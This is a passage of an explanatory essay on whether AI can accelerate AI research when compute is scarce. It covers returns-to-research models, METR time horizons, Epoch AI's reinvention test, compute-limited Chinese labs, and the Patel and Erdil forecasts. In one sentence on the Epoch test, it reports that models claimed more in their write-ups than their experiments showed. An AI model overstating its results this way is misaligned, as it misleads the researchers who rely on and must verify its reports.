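A higher estimate of software progress could reverse that conclusion. The calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but Anson Ho's best guess is that it grows tenfold when all stages of training are counted. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1. The required gain per point then falls from 15% to about 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough. Ho's plausible range is so wide that we can't yet tell from the evidence which side of the threshold AI companies are on.

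Scarce compute affects the second term of this model. If AI labour and experiments are strong complements, each further gain in AI capability adds less research effort, because compute limits how many experiments the new researchers can run. The loop could therefore pass the test one year and fail it the next.

Uneven progress could have the same effect. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces total compute by 45%, and improving it further can never bring the total reduction above 50%. The paper expects such "growth spurts", and expects AI to help most where checking its results takes few resources.

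Revenue from more capable AI could relieve the shortage by paying for more chips. The paper includes this feedback loop in a fuller version of the model but leaves it out of the calculation, partly because it works more slowly.

### Capability and efficiency

Most models of this kind treat research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year students could replace the world's best researcher. Tadepalli avoids this by separating two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

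AI efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly for progress to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster, but the tasks that only humans can do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks. In this model, greater efficiency acts like population growth in theories of economic growth, because it lets the same chips run more AI workers.

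Tadepalli estimated AI capability using METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Based on the range of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to compute, which Tadepalli's model holds fixed.

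The model calculates a return on research for each kind of improvement, and each return must exceed 1. Capability's return is 3.45, but efficiency's is only 1.07 because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. In simulations that varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. A more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases. Uncertainty about efficiency's growth rate also affected the outcome more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

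In this model, "compute" means only inference compute, the chips that run AI researchers. The model leaves out experimental compute, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the acceleration. That omission could decide the result. Tadepalli sets the elasticity between research tasks at 0.61, and if the same figure applied to labour and experiments in the equally weighted example above, unlimited labour could raise research effort only about threefold.

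Some of the other omissions have the opposite effect. In the model, AI never takes over every research task, and an AI with much better judgement than any human about which ideas to pursue counts only as a more efficient worker, even though it might need far fewer experiments.

### AI doing research

AI companies have begun to report how much AI speeds up their work. After spending three months inside Anthropic, METR staff concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably explained most of the acceleration (cited in Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Anthropic says that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

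These figures show that AI labour is useful alongside growing compute, but not what it would achieve with compute held fixed. AI labour also uses compute. According to Patel, the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. At $2.50 per H100-hour, $7,000 would rent about 117 chips for a day. A company short of chips therefore has to choose between running more AI researchers and running more experiments.

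*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI can take over the most creative part of research, inventing a new method. The AI models had to find their own way to get an improvement similar to that from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They had never seen the paper that introduced the technique.

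The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time on experiments, so a complete lack of compute can't explain the result. They also claimed more in their write-ups than their experiments showed, which would leave human researchers with more to check. The test covers only one invention, and the models might have done better on a different one.

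Other evidence suggests that AI agents handle well-defined work better than open-ended research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* compares AI to a picker who can reach only the lower branches. When Andrej Karpathy let agents improve a training program by themselves, the changes that worked were mostly small adjustments to settings. He considered the gains real but not groundbreaking.

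If AI mainly finds the easy improvements, its first contributions will look impressive and then tail off until a better model can find harder ones. How soon that happens is hard to predict. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' AI R&D abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

### Laboratories with less compute

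Chinese AI companies look like a natural experiment in working with scarce compute, because American export controls limit their access to the best chips. Their strongest models trail the leading American models by months, so at first sight skilled researchers seem to have made up for most of the missing compute.

However, a delay of months may be weak evidence about whether research labour can substitute for compute, because effective compute grows so fast. Suppose a company has a tenth of the leader's training compute but equally good software. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and everyone's software improves threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and the smaller company trails by about 11 months. If software improves tenfold a year, it trails by seven to eight months. In both cases, the smaller company needs to keep up with the leader's software but doesn't need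 more research labour than the leader.

Keeping up takes less compute than leading, since a follower can skip many of the experiments that failed for the leaders. It can also use distillation, which trains its model on the outputs of a leader's model, and so benefit from some of the compute the leader used for training. Outsiders don't know how much of the followers' progress comes from copying.

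Some research by companies short of compute is original. In 2024, for example, DeepSeek published a way for transformers to compare words using much less memory. A company short of good chips has a strong reason to look for such savings. A better test of substituting labour for compute would be whether companies with little compute find important methods before the leaders do, and how many researchers they need to do so.

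Whitfill and Wu's estimates don't settle this either, although DeepSeek is one of their four companies. They control for lasting differences between companies, so their estimates rely only on how each company changed over time and not on how a company with little compute compares with one that has a lot. Their data also include DeepSeek only from 2023.

### The forecasts of Patel and Erdil

In November 2026, Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Patel expects automated research to produce so much progress in a single year that AI will equal the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel had thought this would take most of a decade.

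The change of mind came largely from AI's progress in mathematics, where it went from struggling with high school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks these abilities suit AI research even better, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mainly care whether a new method works. A system that keeps trying combinations of known ideas could therefore be extremely valuable to these companies.

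The transformer is Patel's main example. Researchers had already identified its central idea, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier. The original experiments also used little compute, so a shortage of chips doesn't seem to have delayed the discovery.

The analogy with mathematics is weakest on compute. Checking a finished proof takes little compute, and a correct proof stays correct, but testing a training method takes a training run, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. An AI that proposes a thousand times as many methods would still need a way to choose which ones to test. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also accepts that current models lack some basic abilities to learn and that this makes them less productive.

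Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful about progress from software alone. He described the "software-only singularity" in a debate that Patel hosted later that month (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). In this scenario, AI uses a fixed pool of compute and roughly fixed real-world data so much more efficiently that ten years of progress might take six months. This requires the feedback loop to continue through many powers of ten before it fades. Erdil thought the evidence too weak for high confidence and put the chance at 10 to 20% over the next three years. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, put it above 50%.

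Patel and Erdil are partly forecasting different things. Patel's date of 2030 doesn't require compute to stay fixed, so Patel could be right even if software alone never causes an explosion. But they do disagree about automation, since Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, more than a decade after Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers. Full automation covers much more than AI research, but a gap that long is hard to reconcile with Patel's view that expert-level AI in every field would follow soon afterwards.
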